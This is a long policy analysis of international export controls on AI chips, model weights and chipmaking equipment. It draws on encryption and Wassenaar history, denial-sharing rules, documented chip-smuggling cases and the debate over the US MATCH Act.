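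Strict controls on closed models may also make open ones more attractive. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a frontier developer keep open-weight models as insurance, because a foreign government can withdraw a hosted model within days. Their main example is the June directive.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Long before AI, governments tried to control software that people could copy freely. At the start of the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could easily export only software with short keys, typically 40 bits. Key length was a cleaner measure than the number of operations used to train an AI model. A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>n</sup> possible values, so each additional bit doubles the work of trying them all.

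Key length was an exact measure, but the export limit soon became too low to keep messages secure. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two larger computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. American companies complained that foreign competitors could sell stronger products.

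Strong encryption had also spread abroad by then. Philip Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared overseas. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. Supporters later exported PGP's source code as printed books, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, which suggests that an American licence requirement for publishing weights would also be challenged in court.

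International coordination did not preserve the controls on encryption. Wassenaar's members agreed on common key-length limits in December 1998 but dropped the limit for mass-market products two years later. In January 2000, the United States allowed companies to export most retail encryption after a technical review and allowed people to publish source code after notifying the government.

Governments have a better chance of controlling a frontier AI model before publication than they had of controlling encryption, but no better chance afterwards. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, whereas a good programmer could write an encryption program at home. Businesses also needed encryption to protect ordinary trade, so the controls weakened security in the countries that imposed them.

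### Wassenaar's entry on intrusion software

Wassenaar's members made a more recent attempt in December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" by its function, as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then to extract or alter data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The new entries controlled the systems used to create, deliver and operate such software, along with some related technology, but not the software itself. This meant that victims who carried an infected phone abroad would not be exporting a controlled item.

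Security researchers objected that the definition also described much of their own work. To prove that a flaw is serious, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and sends that code to the manufacturer, who may be in another country. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. The United States went back to Wassenaar, whose members agreed in December 2017 to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The US rule took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

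An entry for AI models that can hack would have the same problem. According to Anthropic, the technique behind the June directive was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day.

### Defining a model by computation, tests or name

Training computation is the only one of these measures that a developer can estimate before building the model. A government can use it to decide which projects to look at, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it only for this, followed by tests and risk assessments. Given Kaplan's disclosure, even a first filter would have to be set well below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so testers would have more models to examine.

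OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pretraining loss as another measure to help companies pace their own work. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Its advantage is that it reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. But Kaplan notes that it does not reflect later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could therefore become much better at hacking while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

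Tests measure a model's danger more directly. The assessment of Kimi K3 appeared a week after the model's release, which shows that two governments can agree on test results quickly. A club of countries could require a licence to export the weights of any model that scored clearly above the best open-weight model on agreed tests. Anthropic has proposed a similar comparison for judging how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is, with a score for how much more it lets a user do than existing tools.

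If a control applied to a model's weights, testers would have to assess the model with its safeguards switched off. The Australia Group can exempt vaccines because a vaccine is safe in itself, but Fable relies on classifiers, which are programs separate from its weights. Someone who stole Fable's weights would therefore get much the same thing as someone who stole Mythos's.

The test results would still be open to dispute, because a score depends on how many attempts the testers allow and which tools they give the model. Someone may also get better performance from the same weights a month later. Developers would not know whether they needed a licence until the tests were over. Governments might also be reluctant to publish a detailed description of what makes a model useful to an attacker.

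A list of named models avoids those uncertainties. The Australia Group names pathogens, and exporters can easily understand the entries. But AI models, unlike anthrax, have new versions every few months, so a list of them would need frequent updates. Naming models also raises suspicion about why they were chosen. The R Street Institute objects that the bypass used on Fable also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, so some observers suspected a political motive.

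The most workable entry would probably name only models that had failed published tests, and would use computation to decide which models to test. Mayer Brown points to 0Y521, an existing holding category on the US list, as a place for a first attempt, where the Bureau could publish the technical features that concern it.

Such an entry would apply when a developer copied closed weights to a data centre abroad or shared them with a foreign partner. Licensing officers could require good security before approving the transfer. The hundreds of millions of people who lost access to Fable in June would not need a licence, because they never receive the weights.

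## What would shared licence denials and a no-undercut rule add?

Shared denials and a no-undercut rule would make it harder for a buyer refused by one government to get the same goods from another that has not heard of the refusal. They would help most with chipmaking equipment, which companies in several countries compete to sell. They would do little against the chip smuggling that prosecutors have uncovered, because smugglers generally hide the real buyer instead of asking for a licence.

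### From one refusal to a second decision

Suppose a trading company wants to buy a corrosion-resistant chemical reactor of a kind on the Australia Group's list. The procedure would run as follows:

1. A member's licensing office refuses the export because it fears that the buyer will use the reactor to make chemical weapons.
2. That member sends a denial notification to the Group's chair, who passes it to the other members in confidence.
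3. The trading company tries a manufacturer in another member country, which applies for a licence there.
4. Officials in the second country find the notification and consult the member that sent it.
5. The second country makes its own decision, and it may approve the sale even if the first member still objects.

The duty to consult is fairly narrow. Under the Australia Group's guidelines, two sales are "essentially identical" only if they involve the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications and performance, and the goods are going to the same consignee (the party that receives them). The duty lapses when the first refusal expires or the refusing member withdraws it. It does not cover refusals under catch-all controls, although the Group encourages members to exchange information about those.

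The exception for catch-all denials would be a serious gap for AI. If a club treated refusals under an is-informed letter, such as the one covering Nvidia's H20, as catch-all denials, other members could approve sales of similar chips without consulting anyone.

### Wassenaar's weaker rule

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement report refusals too, but they do not have to consult one another before approving a sale. Under the Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse similar sales. A member that approves an essentially identical sale within three years of another's refusal only has to tell the others within 60 days after the approval. This requirement applies only to the more sensitive dual-use items. For the rest, members report their refusals in summary twice a year, and the suggested format has no space for the buyer's name.

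The chip industry provides an early example of what this allows. In May 1998 the United States refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell a machine for making compound semiconductors to the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute in China, because officials feared the institute would divert it to military uses. The German company Aixtron then sold the institute equivalent equipment, according to *Export Controls*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Emcore lost a sale worth millions of dollars.

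The United States protested to Germany, and in October 2001 it proposed a consultation procedure for Wassenaar, according to U.S. *House Document 107-235*. A year later Wassenaar still had no such rule.

German officials might still have approved the sale after consulting the United States. GAO found that the United States was the only Wassenaar member that considered China's purchases of chipmaking equipment a cause for concern. A no-undercut rule works best when members already agree about the danger and one of them knows more about a particular buyer.

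European Union law has a stronger no-undercut rule. Before approving an export, a member state must consult any other member state that has recently refused an essentially identical one. The national government still makes the decision, but it must explain its reasons if it approves the export.

### Evidence that denial sharing works

The most detailed public evidence on shared denials is more than 20 years old. GAO's *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002) counted 951 denial notifications across the four regimes. Three countries had sent 66% of them. Depending on the regime, between 45% and 65% of members had never reported a denial.

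Some of the members that reported no denials may have had few applications to refuse. Others discouraged exporters from applying. Officials told GAO that Australia, France and Japan did this informally when they expected to deny a licence. If the exporter then drops the sale, there is no denial to report, so other members never learn that the buyer is looking for a supplier.

The United States sent a large share of the denial notifications, but it failed to tell the Australia Group about 27 licences it denied between 1996 and 2001. The destinations included China, India and Syria, and 15 of the cases involved substances that could serve as chemical weapons precursors. The State Department argued that it did not have to report the denials because it had made them for reasons other than chemical or biological weapons concerns. The Australia Group's secretariat disagreed, and the Department's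 records showed that officials had reviewed 13 of the cases for such concerns.

Slow notification was another weakness. The chair of one regime told GAO that a month's delay gave a buyer more than enough time to find another supplier. The Australia Group was then sending out denial notices once a week, on paper. When GAO asked for past notices, American officials retrieved those from the Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar in minutes, because both had electronic systems, but took six months to produce those from the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. The Australia Group may have improved its system since, but Brockmann notes that its denial sharing is strictly confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell.

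Even members could not check whether others were keeping the no-undercut commitment, because they shared refusals but not approvals. If one government approved a sale that another had refused, the other members would probably not notice. One American official told GAO that the regimes were "self-policing" and relied on trust.

Experts told GAO that the Australia Group had cut off some sources of supply and may have raised the cost of acquiring chemical weapons, and that some countries of concern had given up trying. In its chapter of the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, the Group's secretariat also claims that the Group has raised costs. Neither source quantifies the effect or separates the contribution of denial sharing from that of the control lists, national licensing and the treaties. Successful consultations also leave no public record, because both the refusal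 and the conversation stay secret.

Denial sharing cannot reach suppliers in countries outside the Group. In 1997 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies and one in Hong Kong for helping Iran's chemical weapons programme. China was not a member, so its officials would not have received the Group's denial notifications.

### A hypothetical order for 5,000 chips

A data-centre company might ask to buy 5,000 H100s from a supplier in country A. If officials there suspected that the company would pass the chips on to a military laboratory, they would refuse the licence and notify the other members of an AI export-control group.

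The company then goes to country B and orders 625 servers with eight H100s each, again 5,000 chips in total. A notification would alert officials in country B only if they recognised the two orders as essentially identical. They might not if they read the Australia Group's definition literally, because a server is a different piece of equipment from a chip, and the US control list has separate entries for the two.

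An Australia Group principle could solve this problem. Under the group's guidelines, members should not let a buyer get around the controls by purchasing an unlisted product whose main element is a listed component that the buyer could remove. An AI club could likewise compare two orders by the chips they contain, even if the products differ.

The company could also place the second order through a new subsidiary or a reseller, which would change the consignee. Officials would be more likely to spot the connection if each notification named the final user, the parent company and any intermediaries. Wassenaar's format for sensitive items already has spaces for the final user and intermediaries, with their addresses.

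If the company asked country B for only 600 chips, officials would need to know whether country A had objected to the buyer or to the quantity. They should probably refuse the smaller order too if the buyer was a military laboratory, but it might be acceptable if country A had refused because the company could not explain why it needed so many chips. The notification would therefore have to give the reason for the refusal, which is often its most sensitive part.

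Next, the company rents computing time in country C. No chips are shipped to the company, and the data centre may already have a licence for its own chips. Officials in country C would therefore have no new application to compare with the notification. They could warn local data centres about the company, but only by passing on information that another government had shared in confidence.

Ansari points out that a customer refused by one cloud provider can also split its computing among several providers or countries. Even if the US rule on remote access applied to the company, it could match the original order by using seven unconnected data centres, each below the rule's threshold of about 760 H100s.

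Ansari describes one proposal in which providers would count the chip-hours each customer uses and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. Running 5,000 chips for 30 days uses 3.6 million chip-hours. But governments would have to combine the providers' counts to notice that seven providers were each supplying a share of that total.

An AI club would therefore need a broad definition of "essentially identical". It could cover any sale or rental that gave the same final user, or its parent company, a comparable amount of computing power. This would catch more evasion but also lead to more consultations about innocent orders. Large companies buy chips and rent computing time from many suppliers at once, so officials would have to check why a licence was refused before treating later orders as suspicious.

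### What prosecutors have found

The documented diversion cases look quite different from this hypothetical. Most involve false paperwork and a company in Southeast Asia.

| Case | Scale | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in the names of Thai companies, 2023 | 750 servers for about $170 million | Thai companies posed as the buyers | Purchase apparently fell apart by February 2024; three people charged |
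| Janford Realtor, Florida, 2024–25 | About 400 A100s exported | Shipments through Malaysia and Thailand | Officers stopped two further shipments; four people charged |
| Hao Global, Texas, 2024–25 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | False labels such as "adapter modules" | Guilty pleas in October 2025 |
| Super Micro servers, 2024–25 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it sent to China | Resale through a Southeast Asian company | Charges in March 2026, extended in December |
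| Earthmade Computer, California | $300 million of servers | Shipments through Kuala Lumpur | Charges by October 2026 |
| Taiwanese case | 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips | Alleged illegal sales to Chinese customers | Nine people charged in August 2026 |

The Super Micro case is the largest. Prosecutors say the conspirators set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors and the manufacturer's compliance staff. According to Gizmodo, surveillance cameras recorded someone using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers between the boxes and the dummies. According to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), prosecutors added a Chinese electronics executive to the case on 8 December 2026, alleging that the executive was working on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singapore company already under suspicion.

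Taiwan's case shows that enforcement is no longer only American. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan the "central figure". They also charged Super Micro employees.

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, adds up the Florida, Texas, Super Micro and Earthmade cases and gets about $974 million. At the Thai order's average of about $227,000 per server, that would buy roughly 34,000 chips, assuming eight to a server. Newer servers cost more, so the same money would buy fewer chips in those.

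Prosecutors have probably dealt with only a small part of the trade in smuggled AI chips, though estimates of its size are uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months.

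A shared denial file probably would not have stopped any of the six cases. Such a file can help only after a government has refused a licence application, and these defendants allegedly concealed the Chinese buyers rather than applying for licences to supply them. In the Florida case, the defendants had no licences and lied about where the chips were going, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*.

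Warnings about suspicious orders would have been more useful. The Thai order included 600 servers that would have held about 4,800 chips and needed a licence for China. The Daily Signal reports that Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off law enforcement. A club could circulate such tips among its members before anyone applied for a licence. The Australia Group's one or two rounds of meetings a year would be too slow for this, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly moved $510 million of servers in a few weeks.

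Denial sharing may become more useful now that the United States requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur that once needed no licence may now get a refusal, which the United States could share with other governments. But smugglers can set up a new shell company after each refusal. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions how much diversion new licence requirements can prevent, compared with better enforcement of the old ones.

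### Is there anything to undercut?

Sceptics can argue that AI chips do not need a no-undercut rule because the main seller, Nvidia, and its closest competitor, AMD, are both American. If the United States refuses a sale of Nvidia chips, the buyer cannot get them from a Japanese or Dutch manufacturer. A Taiwanese server maker also needs American permission to supply them, because US licensing rules still apply to the chips abroad.

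This is largely right for the most advanced chips at present. It is much less convincing for chipmaking equipment, because each government licenses its own competing companies, and the Emcore case could happen again. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* lists new controls that France, Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and others introduced separately in 2024, several of which cover semiconductors or the machines that make them.

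A no-undercut rule cannot work for these machines unless the members control the same ones. If one country requires a licence and another does not, the second country's officials will never see an application. CSIS reports that a European Commission vice president warned of this problem within the EU, where companies can freely move goods from a country that controls them to one that might not, then export them from there.

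Undercutting can also happen with cloud access. If a government persuaded its own providers to turn a customer away, a provider in another country could still accept that customer. But this is a weaker reason for an Australia Group-style rule, because most cloud rentals do not require a licence.

If a company in South Korea or Japan built a competitive AI chip without American technology, its government could approve sales that the United States had refused. Members might find it easier to agree on a no-undercut rule before such a company exists, while none of them has much business to lose. Huawei is already a rival, but a rule among members would not bind China.

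### Sharing secrets with competitors

A denial notification contains valuable commercial information, which may include who wants to buy a product, how many units they want and what they plan to do with them. The government that receives it may want to help its own companies win orders. If officials passed the information on, those companies could try to sell to the buyer that another country had refused.

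The Australia Group requires every member to have a denial notification system that protects commercial confidentiality. Confidentiality would be harder to protect with AI chips, because so few companies place very large orders. A notice about 50,000 chips for a new data centre in a particular country might identify the customer even without naming it.

Members might also suspect that a refusal had a commercial motive. If the United States had refused H20 licences in May 2025 and asked other members not to sell similar chips, those members' companies would have held back, and two months later they would have seen Washington promise Nvidia licences. Most refusals of AI chip licences would probably come from Washington, so the other members would do most of the consulting and lose most of the sales.

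Sharing approvals as well as refusals would let members check for this kind of unfairness, but approvals contain even more sensitive information. When the United States proposed sharing approvals in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2002, other members worried about revealing companies' proprietary information. Wassenaar members report some approvals, but only as totals every six months, which GAO found too general to reveal undercutting.

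A club could instead have its secretariat keep the approvals and compare them with the refusals. The secretariat would contact the two governments involved only when it found a match, so the other members would not see the details. Members would have to trust the country that ran the secretariat. Australia Group members have good reason to trust Australia, but the United States would be a difficult choice for an AI club because its companies would compete for many of the sales.

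## Could the members agree on controls by consensus?

The members of an AI club could probably agree by consensus to control the most advanced chipmaking machines, because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have already done roughly that. They would find it much harder to agree on controls that cost one member far more than the others. Russia explains most of the recent deadlock at Wassenaar, but close allies have also disagreed badly over the MATCH Act, an American bill that would force allies to match US controls.

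### Three decision rules

CoCom, the Cold War committee that restricted trade with the Soviet bloc, gave its members the most power over one another. They agreed unanimously on what to control, and most sales of listed goods to a communist country also needed every member's consent. If a French company wanted to sell a controlled computer to Moscow, the United States could block the sale. Brunel's proposed semiconductor treaty would bring back this kind of veto.

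Wassenaar replaced CoCom in 1996 and dropped the veto over individual sales. James Lewis, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, describes Wassenaar as part of a wider American effort to bring Russia and its former allies into a cooperative order. Wassenaar's members still need consensus to change the control list, but each government licenses its own exports. The Australia Group works the same way, except that its members must also consult a member that has already refused a sale.

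| | CoCom | Wassenaar | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the list | Unanimous | Consensus | Consensus |
| Individual sales | Most needed every member's consent | Each government decides | Each government decides |
| After another member's refusal | The sale could not go ahead | May approve; must report some approvals | Must consult first, then may approve |
| Target | The Soviet bloc and China | No named state | Chemical and biological weapons anywhere |

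CoCom members could object only to sales they knew about, which weakened their veto in practice. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk of Norway supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine had described the machines to Japanese officials as a simpler model.

Members also split over China. During the Korean War they had adopted tighter limits for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain wanted more trade with China and announced in 1957 that it would stop applying the extra limits. Most other members followed, while the United States kept its own embargo. Although the unanimity rule could keep a government from getting an exception, a government could still abandon part of the arrangement.

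### Forty states in both groups

Wassenaar and the Australia Group have nearly the same members. Each has 42 states, and 40 belong to both. Russia and South Africa are only in Wassenaar, and Cyprus and Iceland are only in the Australia Group. The number of governments that have to agree therefore cannot explain why the Australia Group still updates its lists regularly while Wassenaar has trouble doing so.

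Russia has vetoed additions to Wassenaar's dual-use and munitions lists since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to the law firm Covington. The other members cannot remove it because Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, and CSIS notes that creating one would require Russia's vote. Russia has good reasons to stay, since membership gives it international status and lets it block controls that would hurt it.

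The Australia Group did not need Russia's consent to respond to the 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, which Britain blamed on Russia. In February 2020 the Group's members agreed to control 24 more precursor chemicals, including ingredients for Novichok agents.

However, Covington adds that a few other states joined Russia in vetoing additions at Wassenaar, so removing Russia might not end the deadlock there. The Australia Group also requires less of its members. Treaties already ban chemical and biological weapons, and a company that makes chemical reactors can still sell them to nearly all its customers. The Group's members have never had to decide by consensus on a proposal to cut off a fifth of the sales of one member's most valuable company, which is close to what the Netherlands faces over chipmaking equipment.

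### Getting round a veto

Since 2022, Wassenaar's other members have looked for ways to adopt the controls that Russia blocks. "Wassenaar minus one" at first meant either expelling Russia or carrying on without it, and American and EU officials discussed both options in January 2024. The rules made expulsion impossible, and CSIS warns that an attempt might drive out other members too.

The members could not simply close Wassenaar and start again either. Many countries' export laws refer to its lists, and some non-members, including Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, have adopted similar controls. If Wassenaar dissolved, some of these countries might lose the legal basis for controls that nobody disputes.

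So governments began to write the blocked entries into their own laws, as France, Britain, Japan and others did in 2024. The new national lists are similar because many of their entries came from the same negotiations.

They are not identical, though, and companies complained about the differences. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU said smaller companies have trouble with conflicting national rules. Germany's VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 engineering companies, wanted governments to adopt the proposals discussed at Wassenaar even if Russia vetoed them. Two Swedish industry associations went further and called for a separate EU regime.

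In September 2024 the US Commerce Department created a framework to link these national lists. It works one item at a time:

1. The United States requires a licence to export the item to almost every country, including its allies.
2. A partner country adopts an equivalent control on the same item.
3. The Department adds the partner to a public table for that item.
4. Exporters can then send the item to that country without a US licence.

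Covington gives the example of an entry for quantum computing components. When the framework began, exporters could send everything in the entry to Canada without a licence, but only one part of it to Australia. Australia could qualify for the other parts by adopting its own controls on them. When a country has not adopted a control, American officials generally approve licences if it is a close ally, refuse them if it is China or another country under an arms embargo, and decide case by case otherwise.

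No country can veto a control under this framework, because each country adopts controls when it is ready. CSIS counted 11 countries that had adopted or announced similar controls on at least some of the 24 technologies it covered, and reports that some experts regard this as the future of export controls. An AI club could copy the approach. Members that agreed on an entry could adopt it and trade the item freely among themselves, and the others could join later.

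The framework is a limited substitute for a club. Washington decides which foreign controls are equivalent, so its partners get relief from an American rule but have no vote on it. That relief is worth little to a close ally whose licences the United States would usually approve anyway. The new entries also did not cover AI chips.

### What allies' laws allow

Allen and Goldston examined the laws of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and found that all of them can require licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that no regime has listed. They concluded that allies are only partly right when they say their laws prevent them from matching American controls. EU countries can require these licences under an article of the EU's dual-use regulation that allows national controls for public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it in June 2023 to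 control more chipmaking equipment. Japan controlled 23 types of equipment that year under a 1949 trade law.

The allies lack most of the other American tools:

| Tool | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for listed goods | Yes | Yes, including goods outside the four regimes |
| Licences for named buyers | Entity List, with many Chinese chip and AI companies | The EU has to use sanctions; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers |
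| Licences based on use | Includes making advanced chips in China | Mostly weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Limits on citizens' help to foreign factories | Includes advanced chipmaking in China | Under export law, only for weapons of mass destruction |
| Control of foreign-made goods | Foreign direct product rule | No real equivalent |

South Korea and Taiwan make up for some of this with other laws. South Korea has used a law that protects industrial technology to stop companies from transferring know-how to China, even when no weapons were involved.

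A list without the other tools is fairly easy to evade. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for three groups of chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that Allen and Goldston cite, Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. This was legal because Japan had no power over goods made abroad. A member of an AI club could likewise keep its promise to control a machine while its companies built the same machine abroad.

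But new powers would not help unless governments wanted to use them. American officials generally presume they will refuse a licence for a controlled chip going to China, whereas Japan's controls on equipment reportedly began without that presumption. The Netherlands and Japan announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan began enforcing its controls only in July and the Netherlands only in September. The Financial Times found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, mostly from those two countries.

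### How Washington can act without agreement

Under the foreign direct product rule, a Dutch company may need a US licence to sell a Dutch-made machine to a factory in Shanghai. The rule can apply if the machine, or the main equipment of the plant that made it, is the direct product of American technology or software.

The United States has widened this test several times. Since December 2024, some foreign chipmaking equipment has fallen under the rule if it contains any American integrated circuit. A chip counts as American under the rule even if a foreign company made it, as long as the company used American machines. Allen and Goldston conclude that this covers effectively every chip in the world. Modern chipmaking machines are full of electronics, so a manufacturer could hardly build one without such a chip.

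The Dutch company could ignore the rule, since American officials cannot stop a shipment in the Netherlands. But it could then face American penalties and lose American parts, software and customers, a risk that most large technology companies cannot take.

The United States has used exemptions from the rule to reward allies. The December 2024 version restricted sales of South Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, even from South Korea itself, but left open an exemption if South Korea adopted equivalent controls. This gives allies an incentive to agree, but the result is hard to call consensus, because their alternative to writing the American control into their own law is to have Washington apply it to their companies.

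### Who pays for the controls

Controls on chipmaking equipment would cost the Netherlands and Japan the most. *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites figures from the annual report of the Dutch equipment maker ASML. Chinese customers accounted for 29.1% of the company's sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion. ASML expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026, which would be roughly €6.5 billion if total sales stayed the same.

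ASML would keep some of this business even under a strict control, since Chinese factories also buy older machines to make simple chips. But a control that included servicing would affect machines ASML has already sold. The company earned €8.2 billion worldwide in 2025 from servicing and upgrading machines, a quarter of its sales. A lithography machine needs regular maintenance and software updates, and a factory that couldn't get them would gradually become unable to use the machine.

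Japan's largest equipment maker, Tokyo Electron, is even more exposed. China accounted for roughly 40% of its sales in the year to March 2025, according to its results. Canon and Nikon, which make lithography machines, could lose business too.

South Korea's position is different because its largest chip companies buy these machines. Samsung and SK Hynix run big memory factories in China, which need new equipment and maintenance. They would lose much more from a control covering all of China than from one limited to Chinese-owned factories. They also sell high-bandwidth memory, so they lose sales when Washington restricts it.

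This uneven distribution of costs is a problem for any group that works by consensus. All members share the security benefit of a control, but most of the cost can fall on one or two companies in one country, whose government can veto the control. Other members can narrow the control until that government accepts it, or offer compensation.

Compensation has a precedent in CoCom's early years, when Western Europe depended on American aid. A 1951 US law threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, though presidents generally made exceptions for allies. Today the United States could offer research money, lower tariffs or orders from new American chip factories. A government might accept help for its affected suppliers more readily than a payment to a very profitable company.

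Even so, compensation would be hard to calculate. Members would have to estimate what a company would have sold without the control, and ASML already expected China's share of its sales to fall by about a third in a year. A generous offer would also encourage other governments to hold out for compensation. But without any, the Netherlands and Japan would have to pay for a policy designed mainly in Washington, and either could refuse.

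### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would add a deadline to the threat of using the foreign direct product rule. Members of both parties introduced it in the House and Senate in April 2026. American officials would list the chipmaking equipment that China cannot yet make well enough or in large enough quantities, along with the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. They would then ask allies to control the same equipment and to refuse sales and servicing to those factories. If an ally missed the deadline, the United States would have to apply its own controls to that country's exports.

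The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is the stricter of the two main texts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which the House sponsor offered later in April, gives allies more time:

| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
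| Possible extension | Once, by up to 90 days | Once, by up to 60 days |
| Equipment covered at a minimum | All immersion lithography machines, several kinds of etching and deposition tools, and everything that already needs a licence | Equipment that the US or an ally already presumes it will refuse, plus certain entries on the US control list |
| Chinese companies covered | Makers of advanced chips and of chipmaking equipment; SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei | Makers of advanced chips and of chipmaking equipment; SMIC, CXMT and YMTC |
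| Expiry | None | After five years |

Immersion lithography machines, the generation before EUV, print through a thin layer of water to get finer lines. They are an important part of ASML's business in China.

Both texts contain concessions to allies. They exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, which would protect Samsung and SK Hynix, and they let an ally use a different legal method if it has "the same practical effect". The Senate bill describes a diplomatic agreement, with "positive incentives", as the best way to align controls. It calls for officials to assess such incentives but provides no money for them.

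Supporters say the bill would close a gap left by diplomacy. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, it aims to stop China from buying advanced tools from non-American suppliers, purchases that also put American manufacturers at a disadvantage. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, makes a similar case in its endorsement, *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026). The stockpiling of 2023 supports their concern about delay, since Chinese factories could keep buying while negotiations continued.

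The Dutch government has led the opposition. On 2 December 2026 Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", unilateral and "extra-jurisdictional", according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). Dutch and European officials also argue that the bill would speed up China's development of rival machines.

The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had made a more specific complaint to parliament the week before. *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, says he objected that the bill also covers technology that cannot be used to make AI chips. He promised to resist the law even if Congress passed it.

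Other Europeans have backed the Dutch. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", and denied that European controls leak. France's trade minister said that all EU instruments remained available, though France would not react impulsively.

Congress had not passed the bill by 8 December. In July, lawmakers moved to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on AI chips (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). This greatly improved its chances of becoming law, because the defence bill passes almost every year. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

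A vote on the bill was expected in mid-December. The Dutch news agency ANP, in Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), saw almost no chance of defeat as long as the bill stayed in the defence package. But it may not stay there. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the proposal too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue against the bill.

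### Do threats produce agreement?

American pressure on allies over export controls has had mixed results. The clearest failure was in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts. The United States lifted the restrictions after five months and announced that the allies would work together on trade with the Soviet bloc, but France promptly denied joining any such agreement.

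Pressure worked better after the Toshiba case became public in 1987. Congress moved to punish the companies, and Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports. The pressure probably worked better because Japan had already agreed to control the machines. The United States was asking Japan to enforce a shared rule, whereas in 1982 the United States had asked Europeans to give up trade they considered legitimate.

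The 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment fall between these cases. The United States acted alone in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan announced controls five months later. They might not have acted so soon without American pressure. But their controls were weaker than the American ones, as might be expected from governments that agreed with only part of the policy.

Lewis argues that threats will not win European support for the MATCH Act. Europe's main security worry is Russia, and Europeans doubt that the United States takes it seriously enough, so they have little reason to help Washington on China. Lewis points out that Wassenaar took almost three years to negotiate, while the Senate bill allows 150 days. His broader claim, that chips are not really a chokepoint, is less convincing for the most advanced machines, which only ASML can supply.

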